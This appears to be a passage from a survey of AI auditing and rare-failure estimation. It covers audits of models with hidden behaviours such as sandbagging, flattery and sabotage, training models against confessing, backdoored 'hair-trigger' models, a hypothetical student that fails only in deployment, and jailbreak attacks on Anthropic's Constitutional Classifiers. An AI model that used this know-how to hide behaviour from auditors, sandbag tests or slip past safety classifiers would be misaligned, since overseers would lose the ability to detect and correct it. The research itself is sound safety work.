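An audit of one model with one hidden objective can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or making up citations about AI safety. For each behaviour, they trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it.

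Many of these models readily confessed, so the researchers had an automated attacker extract confessions and another model rewrite the answers without the admission. They then trained the models against confessing. The milder version trained them on the rewritten answers. The harsher version also penalised the original confessions and reduced confessions further.

The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It could submit ten guesses per investigation, and one correct guess counted as success.

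| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it uses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Prompts | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | Prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | Prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | Prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | Prompts | 30.9% |
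| Steering towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

Text completion drops the chat format and has the target model continue raw text. User sampling has it write the user's next message. Prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. The helper model writes many varied prompts for the technique and returns all the results.

User sampling exposed a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When asked to write the user's part of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditing agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped.

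The five internal tools did best on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, averaging 46.9% compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the harsher training, they scored lower than chat alone, by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 for conversation-trained ones. Text completion with a helper reached more than 80% on document-trained models with either the milder or the harsher training.

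Models that learned from conversations and received the harsher training were the hardest to audit. Agents identified their behaviour 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. These models are also the most similar to a distilled student, because the conversations came from a Claude model role-playing the behaviour.

Some tools produced good evidence that the agent then wasted, which Sheshadri and colleagues call a tool-to-agent gap. They give three reasons:

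- Agents often left a tool unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, they never tried it.
- Noisy results distracted them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them spent those questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they did not have.
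- They failed to draw the right conclusion. One model cheated at programming by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but agents went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Haiku 4.5 was a small model even then, and the tools may rank differently with a stronger agent, which might make better use of the same evidence. The effect of how a target model was trained is harder to dismiss, because the same agent used the same tools on every target.

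The training against confession also gives some support to the worry that penalising what a detector flags only teaches a student to hide it. An auditor who relied on confessions would have seen a large improvement, although the behaviour was still there. The evidence is limited because the researchers included examples of the behaviour in that training to preserve it, whereas a developer would be trying to remove it. Still, developers can guard against hiding by keeping some detectors out of training and using them for an independent check.

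### When somebody tries to fool the auditors

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent caught all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared both harmless ones. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide their behavior.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a much harder task, which was to find models that sandbag, meaning they conceal an ability during a test. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, that did not affect their scores. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training the models. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly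 flagging the other three models.

The sandbaggers were hardest to detect when they had learned to imitate a real weaker model, and distilling that model's output probabilities into them helped the deception. Linear probes, which look for a single direction in the activations associated with deception, gave better evidence than reading transcripts, but the distracting habits also triggered the probes.

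The auditors then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on one correct worked example restored a sandbagging model's full ability, but it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too. The team ended up classifying two out of five correctly, still worse than guessing. Taylor and colleagues concluded that removing sandbagging this way is easier than detecting it. Removal alone may be enough for testing abilities, where an unnecessary example does little harm. It wouldn't help with the payroll student, because its developers don't yet know which action to demonstrate.

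### Are planted failures too easy?

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones because training a finished model on one narrow subject can leave that subject active inside the model even on unrelated prompts. An auditor can then look for concepts that don't belong in the conversation.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method used to plant a quirk in a model affects whether an investigator can find it. They gave small models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods, and tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also distilled the quirks into students built on a different base model, to rule out subliminal learning. An investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained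 models and 16.3% of the time in students distilled from such models. When the teacher had acquired its quirk through preference training (learning which of two answers is better), the figure for students was 5.6%.

Distilled students may not pick up the odd style of the original training data, because they learn the quirk mixed in with the teacher's normal writing. If so, interpretability tools will do worse on distilled students than most published tests imply. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact ratio may not hold for larger ones. But the finding fits *How to train your model organism* (2026), which reports that measures of a planted model's realism correlate with how easily auditors can read it.

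Failures that nobody planted may involve no out-of-place concept for an auditor to notice. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of unexpected behaviours from open models and tested their causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B said in 26 of 30 tries that a function returned random numbers from 2 to 9, when the actual range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 tries.

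A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, then had to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. It predicted no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than it did from the transcript alone. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

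The payroll student is likely to pose the same problem, since features for files, processes and deletion all belong in a clean-up job.

Evidence from a model's internals has led auditors to the cause of at least one natural failure. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its activations represented the user as a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples. Karvonen and colleagues object that Opus could guess this cause from a description of the behaviour alone, so the auditors might have found it without the internal evidence. The auditors had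 also already seen the failure when they began looking for its cause.

### Models that answer alike but learn differently

Prompt-based tools did best in most AuditBench comparisons, but they can't show how a model will behave after its weights change. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can give identical answers to every possible prompt and still behave quite differently after one more training step.

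A model with two weights shows why. Let the output be $y=w_2w_1x$. With $w_1=w_2=1$, the output always equals the input, and the same is true with $w_1=100$ and $w_2=0.01$. If $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the product $w_2w_1$, a small training step of size $\alpha$ changes that product by about

$$-\alpha g\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

The bracket is 2 for the first model and about 10,000 for the second, so the same training example moves the second model about 5,000 times as far, even though no prompt could have distinguished the two models before the update. A large network has enough freedom for someone to choose the direction of the movement too, so that a benign update produces a particular harmful answer.

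Bakman and colleagues trained language models to give safe answers at first but harmful ones after one update on 32 ordinary instructions. A small Llama model trained this way answered 95% of the harmful requests in a standard test safely before the update and 8.5% after it. An ordinary copy of the same model stayed at about 97%. Updating the sabotaged model on instructions from another collection lowered its rate of safe answers to 22%, while updating it on mathematics problems left the rate at 92%.

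Somebody had to build this fragility deliberately, and Bakman and colleagues do not claim that it arises in normal training. It matters most for a company that tests a model from an outside supplier and then adapts it to its own data. For a student distilled in-house, the lesson is to repeat the safety tests after every update, including harmless ones.

A little training can also serve as a test. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable weights to change. They then compare the result with training all of those weights:

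$$R=\frac{\text{strength of the behaviour after training a fraction } p}{\text{strength of the behaviour after training them all}}$$

If a model can already produce a behaviour, it should take fewer weights to bring it out. Chowdhury and colleagues had searched a huge number of prompts and found some that made the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims and 0 for each of the other two behaviours.

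Kane and colleagues also planted five behaviours that appeared only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review the answer. Ten prompt-based attacks could not distinguish these models from harmless controls, but training 5% of the weights distinguished them for every behaviour. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, which is a great advantage against backdoors, but does need to name the behaviour and have another model or behaviour for comparison. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

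The payroll company could write examples of an agent switching off security monitoring and compare how readily the student and the older agent model learn from them. Nobody has tested whether this method would detect a general habit of clearing obstacles.

### Comparing a student with its teacher

Most auditors have no reference model to compare with the one they are auditing, but auditors of a distilled student can use its teacher and often the model it started from. Szablewski and colleagues got their best results mostly by comparing a model's activations with those of a reference model, a method called model diffing. This method leaves far less to inspect because it subtracts what the two models have in common.

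Subtraction works only if the two networks have the same internal layout, which many students and teachers don't. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, get round this by learning features for both models at once. They divide the features into three sets, $I_A$ for model A alone, $I_B$ for model B alone and $I_C$ for both. Apart from a small extra term, the training minimises

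$$\Big\lVert h^A-\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_C} f_i\,d_i^A\Big\rVert^2+\Big\lVert h^B-\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_C} f_i\,d_i^B\Big\rVert^2$$

where $h^A$ and $h^B$ are the two models' activations on the same text. Earlier versions let every feature serve both models, which pushed the training towards shared features and away from the differences that auditors want.

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model. Without directing the search towards politics, they found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Changing the strength of the Qwen feature turned censorship of sensitive topics on and off. In an artificial test with known answers, their method found more of the real differences than earlier versions but usually raised more false alarms. The researchers consider that a good trade for safety work,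 and it is, provided somebody follows up each alarm by testing the model's behaviour.

Developers would need to compare a distilled student with both its teacher and a clean starting model. Comparing it with the teacher would hide any flaw the student inherited, because the flaw would count as a shared feature. The comparison with the starting model could reveal an inherited flaw, but it would be mixed in with everything else the student learned during distillation.

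The company can't compare the student's activations with the payroll team's, because forty agents and an engineer have no single set of activations. It can still compare their answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method in which a language model reads two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts, lists the differences and groups those that recur. This method performs about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders. With the team as teacher, 1,000 questions would take about a million calls. The company would learn how the student usually differs from the team, but 1,000 questions are far too few to reveal a rare failure.

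## Measuring failure rates too small to see by sampling

Hubinger's estimate of how little a clean test record proves comes from a short calculation. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, every call has the same unknown chance $r$ of failing, and all values of $r$ are equally likely beforehand. Suppose the student passes $m$ tests without a failure. Averaging over the values of $r$, weighted by how likely each was to produce that record, the probability that the next $n$ real calls are also clean is

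$$\frac{\int_0^1(1-r)^{m+n}\,dr}{\int_0^1(1-r)^{m}\,dr}=\frac{m+1}{m+n+1}$$

and the probability of at least one failure is therefore $n/(m+n+1)$, or just under one half when $m=n$ and about 1% when $m=100n$.

Hubinger calls the starting assumption conservative because it gives even odds that an untested student fails on more than half its calls. A more optimistic developer might give even odds that the rate is below one in 1,000, by setting the probability of a rate below $r$ to $r^{0.1}$. If the student then passed as many tests as there will be real calls, the chance of a failure in those calls would be 7% instead of 50%. The tests are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption.

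By the rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in $m$ independent tests can exclude failure rates above about $3/m$ with 95% confidence. This is because a student with failure rate $r$ passes all $m$ tests with probability $(1-r)^m\approx e^{-rm}$, which drops to 5% when $rm$ is about 3. A thousand clean tests therefore can't exclude a failure rate of 0.3%. If a payroll system calls the student 1,000 times to produce one answer, that rate would mean about three failures per answer. Excluding rates above one in a billion takes about three billion clean tests.

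Developers need fewer tests if they can recover from the first failure. Hubinger finds that if the chance of one failure in deployment is $\epsilon$, the chance of at least $d$ failures is roughly $\epsilon^d$. If it takes two failures to do irreversible harm, a 1% chance of one failure means roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of such harm.

He also considers a student whose goal is to pass every test and then fail in deployment. It can't tell tests from deployment, so it can only choose how often to fail at random. If it chooses the rate most likely to achieve its goal and passes the tests, it fails in deployment with probability $n/(m+n)$, almost exactly the answer above. With 100 tests for every deployment call, this student would pass the tests 37% of the time.

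All these results require the tests and the real calls to come from one distribution, so they don't cover backdoors or other off-distribution failures.

### Oversampling the dangerous inputs

Testers can learn about much rarer failures if they concentrate on inputs where failure is likely and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in real use, $q(x)$ its probability in a test distribution that the testers choose, and $c(x)$ equal to 1 if the student fails on $x$ and 0 otherwise. Then

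$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,c(x)\right]$$

The weight $p(x)/q(x)$ makes a failure count less when the testers made its input more common. Redwood's estimate for its injury filter also used weights, but for a different reason.

Consider a student that turns off the security monitoring in response to two kinds of request. In real use, 8 requests in a million ask it to free up memory on a live server, and 2 in a million ask it to silence a noisy alert. It fails on all of these and on nothing else, so its true failure rate is one in 100,000. The testers raise the shares of these requests to 20% and 10%, and draw 1,000 requests. They see about 200 failures of the first kind, each with weight $0.000008/0.2=0.00004$, and about 100 of the second, each with weight $0.000002/0.1=0.00002$. The estimate is

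$$\frac{200\times0.00004+100\times0.00002}{1000}=0.00001$$

which is correct. An ordinary sample of 1,000 requests would almost certainly have contained no failures.

Suppose the student also fails on a third kind of request, which makes up 30 in a million in real use but only one in a million in the test distribution, because nobody suspected it. In 999 tests out of 1,000, the sample won't contain this kind, and the estimate will be a quarter of the true rate. In the remaining test, the sample will contain one such failure, whose weight of 30 will raise the estimate to 3%. The estimate is right on average over many tests, but a developer who runs only one will almost certainly get a falsely reassuring answer.

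Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, automated the choice of test distribution. They used language models with one, two and four layers, and counted a failure whenever the model's top choice for the next token was one particular target token. Each input was a string of tokens drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish text. To learn the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. They then picked 256 targets with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 calls to the model, with which ordinary sampling nearly always finds no failures.

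The first method samples an input token more often if it pushes the model towards the target output on average, as measured by gradients. It treats each position in the input separately, so it can miss a target that appears only when, say, the last two tokens match. The second method takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that make the target more likely. The first method worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

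### Estimating without finding a failure

Like adversarial training, importance sampling depends on finding a failing input, and it estimates the failure rate as zero if the search finds none. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Although nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, treating the outputs as random gives an estimate of $2^{-256}$ for that code's probability.

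Activation extrapolation estimates a failure rate by running the model on ordinary inputs, fitting a distribution to its activations or output scores, and estimating how much of that distribution lies in the region where failure would occur. The simplest version fits a bell curve to the difference between the target token's score and the highest score among the other tokens. This version did hardly better than guessing the same rate for every token.

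The better version, quadratic logit decomposition, rescales the final-layer activations so that the part of each along one chosen direction is uncorrelated with the remainder. It then splits each activation into these two parts and combines every first part with every remainder, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. It sorts the parts so that it can count the failures without checking every combination.

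Suppose a failure requires both parts to be unusually large, and each is large once in 10,000 inputs. A sample of 65,536 would contain six or seven examples of each, but almost certainly no input where both are large. Recombining the parts gives an estimate of one in 100 million, which is correct if they are independent. If a large first part makes a large remainder ten times less likely, the estimate is ten times too high. This can happen even when the parts have zero correlation overall, because they can still be linked at their extremes.

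In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling beat activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. They scored an estimate $\hat r$ of the true rate $r$ by

$$\frac{r}{\hat r}-\ln\frac{r}{\hat r}-1$$

which is zero for a perfect estimate, 6.7 for one that is ten times too low and 1.4 for one that is ten times too high. The scores flatter the methods somewhat. The formula is undefined when an estimate is zero, so Wu and Hilton first passed each method's estimates through a correction curve fitted to targets whose true rates they knew. A developer facing an unknown failure has no such targets.

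### Reaching a rare event in steps

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) proposes a new method and a new scoring rule. The method, a form of multilevel splitting, replaces one very rare event with a chain of more common ones. If one case in ten passes each level, nine levels reach an event with a probability of one in a billion.

The method works on the model's final-layer activations:

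1. Fit a distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, and draw a population from it.
2. Score each member by the target token's margin over its strongest competitor.
3. Set a threshold from the scores, record the share of the population above it, and discard the rest.
4. Refill the population with copies of the survivors, and move the copies around at random without letting any fall below the threshold.
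5. Repeat until the threshold reaches the point of failure, then multiply the recorded shares.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the data. Parulekar and Liu used one with heavier tails than a normal distribution. It did much better in tuning, but it still treats the coordinates as independent. A mismatch in its tails caused some severe underestimates, most visibly on the hexadecimal inputs.

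Their scoring rule remains finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate:

$$B(r,\hat r)=\int_r^{\hat r}\frac{t-r}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the score finite, and a further weight keeps rarer targets from counting less. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, setting $\alpha=2$ gives Wu and Hilton's rule, while $\alpha=1.5$ penalises tenfold overestimates and underestimates equally.

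Which method performs best depends on $\alpha$. On the same benchmark, multilevel splitting came first at $\alpha=1.5$ for the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition for the two-layer model. At $\alpha=2$, quadratic logit decomposition beat multilevel splitting because its errors were mostly overestimates. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets.

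A safety team would usually rather overestimate a failure rate than underestimate it, but this is only a weak reason to choose a biased method, because the team could multiply a less biased estimate by a safety factor. That factor would have to be large here, because the errors of multilevel splitting varied more across targets. Its advantage also appears mainly for the rarest targets, where the reference rates are least reliable because a one-in-a-billion target turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

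These three approaches estimate failure rates over a distribution of inputs, and researchers have checked them against known rates as low as one in a billion. But the models in those tests had at most four layers, and each "failure" was a single token that a developer could block. Wu and Hilton note that developers could define failure more broadly, for example as code that another model judges to contain bugs. Nobody has yet shown that the estimates stay accurate for failures of that kind.

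### Rare answers to one request

A language model can also fail on an input that it usually handles well, because it chooses its words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

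That comparison depends heavily on the judge, another model that labelled the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model being tested never gave a harmful one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes. Measuring very rare failures requires a judge whose error rate is much lower than the failure rate.

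To avoid taking 10,000 samples, the researchers applied importance sampling to the answers instead of the inputs. They made an unsafe version of each model by weakening the activation direction associated with refusing requests. They then sampled answers from this version and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

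These weights can become extreme because they multiply over every token. If the unsafe version made each token of a 2,000-token answer 1% more likely than the original did, the weight would be about two in a billion. Angell and colleagues therefore kept the two models close by mixing their probabilities and by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens. They tuned the strength of the steering, the mixture and the switching point on 10% of the requests, choosing the settings that best covered the original model's harmful answers.

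The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples, and it could estimate failure rates near one in 10,000 with 500 samples. An ordinary sample of 500 would miss a failure that rare 95% of the time. The method also estimated rates of flattery and invented facts at least as well as ordinary sampling did, and its advantage was largest where those failures were rarest.

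The comparison is weak at very low rates. A one-in-10,000 failure appears about once in a reference sample of 10,000, and Angell and colleagues left out requests with no failures in the reference sample. Some of their estimates are around one in a trillion, which no practical amount of sampling could confirm. The unsafe version must also produce the harmful answers that the original would. A payroll company could steer its student towards switching off security monitoring, but a version steered towards answering criminal requests might never do so.

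Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe a method that doesn't need a steered model. It cuts an answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change so that unusual answers become more common. It then corrects for this bias, as importance sampling does. They tested it on a small model trained on children's stories, and the rare event was a story that is very hard to read.

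An estimate for one request may not apply to a slightly different one, so developers need to know how the risk varies across requests. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that Phi-4 would answer harmfully about five times in a trillion. For one rewording, the estimate was 1.5 times in 1,000, about 300 million times higher.

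### Forecasting a large deployment from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, look for a pattern in the riskiest requests of a small test and use it to predict the riskiest requests in a much larger deployment. For each test request, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one request in $n$ reaches. Their forecast assumes that for large $n$

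$$-\ln Q(n)=c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants. This comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, and it makes the tail a straight line after a suitable transformation. They fit the line to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extend it.

For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the forecast, it shrinks by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The riskiest request in 100,000 would then have an exponent of about 1.8, which is a probability of about 1.7%. A model that looked safe in testing would fail on that request about once in 60 tries.

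Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some of the rest must have been off by several orders of magnitude. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test requests, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail forecast.

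Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to measure but misses other ways to give the same instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for key words. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, though the probabilities being forecast were much higher. The forecasts also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the varied inputs were system prompts for ordinary jobs.

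Sampling many answers per request takes a lot of compute, which Angell and colleagues' method could reduce. They also made a simpler forecast of the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests has a risk above $\tau$. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of requests whose risk is at most $\tau$, this chance is $1-F(\tau)^n$. They estimated $F$ from 30% of their reworded requests, and it predicted the other 70% well. But each original request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every original appeared in both groups, and the new requests were similar to those used for the estimate.

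The post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* argues that Jones and colleagues' pattern may reflect differences between prompts in a dataset more than variation in one model's answers in a given situation. That seems right, and it limits how far developers can trust the forecast. The ten riskiest test requests can reveal a gradual rise in risk, but they contain no information about a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in the test, because such a failure doesn't follow the same trend.

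### When the deployment inputs are different

The methods estimate different quantities and fail for different reasons:

| Method | What it estimates | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean trials | Failure rate over a distribution of inputs | The failure is rarer than the test can detect |
| Importance sampling over inputs | Failure rate over a distribution of inputs | The search misses an important kind of input |
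| Recombining activations | Failure rate over a distribution of inputs | The recombined parts are linked at their extremes |
| Multilevel splitting | Failure rate over a distribution of inputs | The fitted activations have the wrong tails |
| Steering and reweighting | Failure rate for one request | The steered model shows different failures |
| Tail forecasting | Highest or total risk over many requests | The tail changes shape beyond the test |

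None of these methods automatically handles an unknown change in the inputs. Jones and colleagues studied only changes in the number of requests, and suggest using past customer requests or a small trial release to keep the test representative. If developers know the new distribution, they can apply the first four methods to it directly. With importance sampling, they can sometimes reuse old results by recalculating the weights.

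Wu and Hilton suggest a way to deal with an unknown distribution, which is to test on one so wide that it gives some probability to every input the student could meet. Suppose the wide distribution makes every input at least $1/K$ times as likely as it will be in deployment. Then

$$\Pr_{\text{deployment}}[\text{failure}]\;\le\;K\cdot\Pr_{\text{wide}}[\text{failure}]$$

whatever else changes. This is the kind of guarantee that worst-case reliability needs, but it requires extraordinarily small estimates. If $K$ is a million and the developers will accept one failure in a billion calls, they must show that the rate on the wide distribution is below one in $10^{15}$. By the rule of three, that would take three million billion clean tests.

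The probability is far lower for the RSA-2048 backdoor. A distribution that includes random primes of the right length can produce the factors, but with a probability below one in $10^{300}$. Only an estimate based on how the student works could be useful for an event that improbable. Wu and Hilton add that the catastrophe check would have to be very strict, so that the student couldn't trigger it by accident on the random text that makes up most of a wide distribution.

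### Training on the estimate

If the estimate changes smoothly with the student's weights, developers can use gradient descent to reduce it. In the adversarial training objective, the estimate would replace the worst-case term, which nobody knows how to compute.

Wu and Hilton point out that using importance sampling here is essentially ordinary adversarial training, since both rely on finding failing inputs. Activation extrapolation differs because it can provide a training signal for the student even when nobody has found an input on which it fails. ARC (the Alignment Research Center) explores estimates of this kind in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*.

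An estimator that is accurate on ordinary models can still be unsafe to train against, because training may lower the estimate without lowering the risk. In the earlier example, two large parts together caused a failure. Each occurred once in 10,000 inputs, and both the true rate and the estimate were one in 100 million. Suppose training makes each part ten times rarer but also makes them always occur together. The estimate drops to one in 10 billion, while the true rate rises to one in 100,000.

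ARC avoids assuming that cases it hasn't examined resemble the ones it has. This is demanding because it rules out relying on a clean test record, which is reassuring only if the unseen cases resemble the tests. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimates without this assumption are possible for a simple kind of network, with random weights and random inputs drawn from a bell curve. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of the activations one layer at a time, without running any inputs through the network. It tracks the activations' averages, how they vary together, and, for more accuracy, further quantities called cumulants that measure departures from a bell curve.

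This helps with rare events. Suppose the calculation shows that an output follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that it exceeds 6 is then about one in a billion, and calculating that takes no more work than calculating the chance that it exceeds 1. Ordinary sampling would need about a billion inputs to produce one such output. In Wu, Lecomte and colleagues' experiments, the method's advantage over sampling grew as the event became rarer.

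They also proved that for networks of a fixed depth, the method can reach a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, when the required accuracy is high enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions. In experiments with a more common activation function, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

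In a small demonstration from the same work, the researchers trained a student network to match a random teacher of a different width. In this method, which they call mechanistic distillation, they calculated the average mismatch instead of sampling it, and could train on the result because the estimates are differentiable. The demonstration shows that an estimate made without samples can serve as a training signal, though the teacher was untrained.

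Failure rates are much harder to estimate for a trained language model, because training creates structure that breaks the calculation's assumptions. ARC plans to track that structure as it forms during training and give it to the estimator as advice. Inspecting only the finished network would reveal little if someone had scrambled it. An ARC researcher concedes in his 2026 account of the plan that the group doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type.

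The plan also needs a description of the inputs the student will receive. ARC is willing to learn this from samples, reasoning that training may have shaped a model to fool people but nothing has shaped the world's data to do so. That is reasonable for inputs from ordinary customers, but some users will choose inputs because they make the student fail.

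## Failure rates in released models and their safety filters

Some customers already choose their inputs to make a model fail, and a few want help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. One of Anthropic's defences against them is a separate classifier that, much like Redwood's injury filter, blocks a conversation when its estimated danger exceeds a threshold.

### Constitutional Classifiers

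*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model invent examples of each. It then trained two classifiers on these examples. One checks the request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any word. Most of the labels came from the written rules rather than from paid labelers, whom Redwood had used for its snippets.

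Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the attackers' 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions, though long, rambling answers scored too high.

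One other report seemed at first to have answered everything. The classifier had correctly flagged the model's answer, but a programming error let the model write up to 128 more tokens afterward.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product. Redwood's generator could replace a rejected sentence, but a customer whose question is blocked gets no answer. Anthropic therefore trained smaller classifiers with many more examples of harmless content. These raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and required 23.7% more computation. In an automated test on chemical weapons, the guarded model resisted over 95% of attacks of types held out of training, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the human attackers spent their thousands of hours on the prototype, so their results are little evidence of how well the version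 with the low refusal rate resists attack.

### A cheaper successor

Further attacks on the 2025 design succeeded by disguising the request or the answer, so that neither classifier could recognise the harm from its own half of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fixed this by having one classifier read both halves together. Disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 49%, and another cut it to 32.3%.

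The final system starts with a linear probe on activations that the guarded model has already computed, because running a second model on all traffic would take a lot of compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their two scores. Cunningham and colleagues trained an early version of the probe by distillation, using the probabilities that a much larger classifier assigned to each conversation. On about 7,000 exchanges from past attacks, the distilled probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, using a tiny fraction of the compute.

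Its mistakes also overlapped less with the Haiku classifier's than two separate classifiers' mistakes did with each other. This is useful evidence on Christiano's vote among copies, because checkers become more independent when they use different evidence, here the model's activations and its text. The combination also performed better than either one alone.

The table compares four versions. A serious failure is a method that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Refusals are shown as a share of ordinary traffic. Cost is relative to the 2025 design, which Anthropic rebuilt for the comparison.

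| System | Attack queries | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 queries | Refusals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
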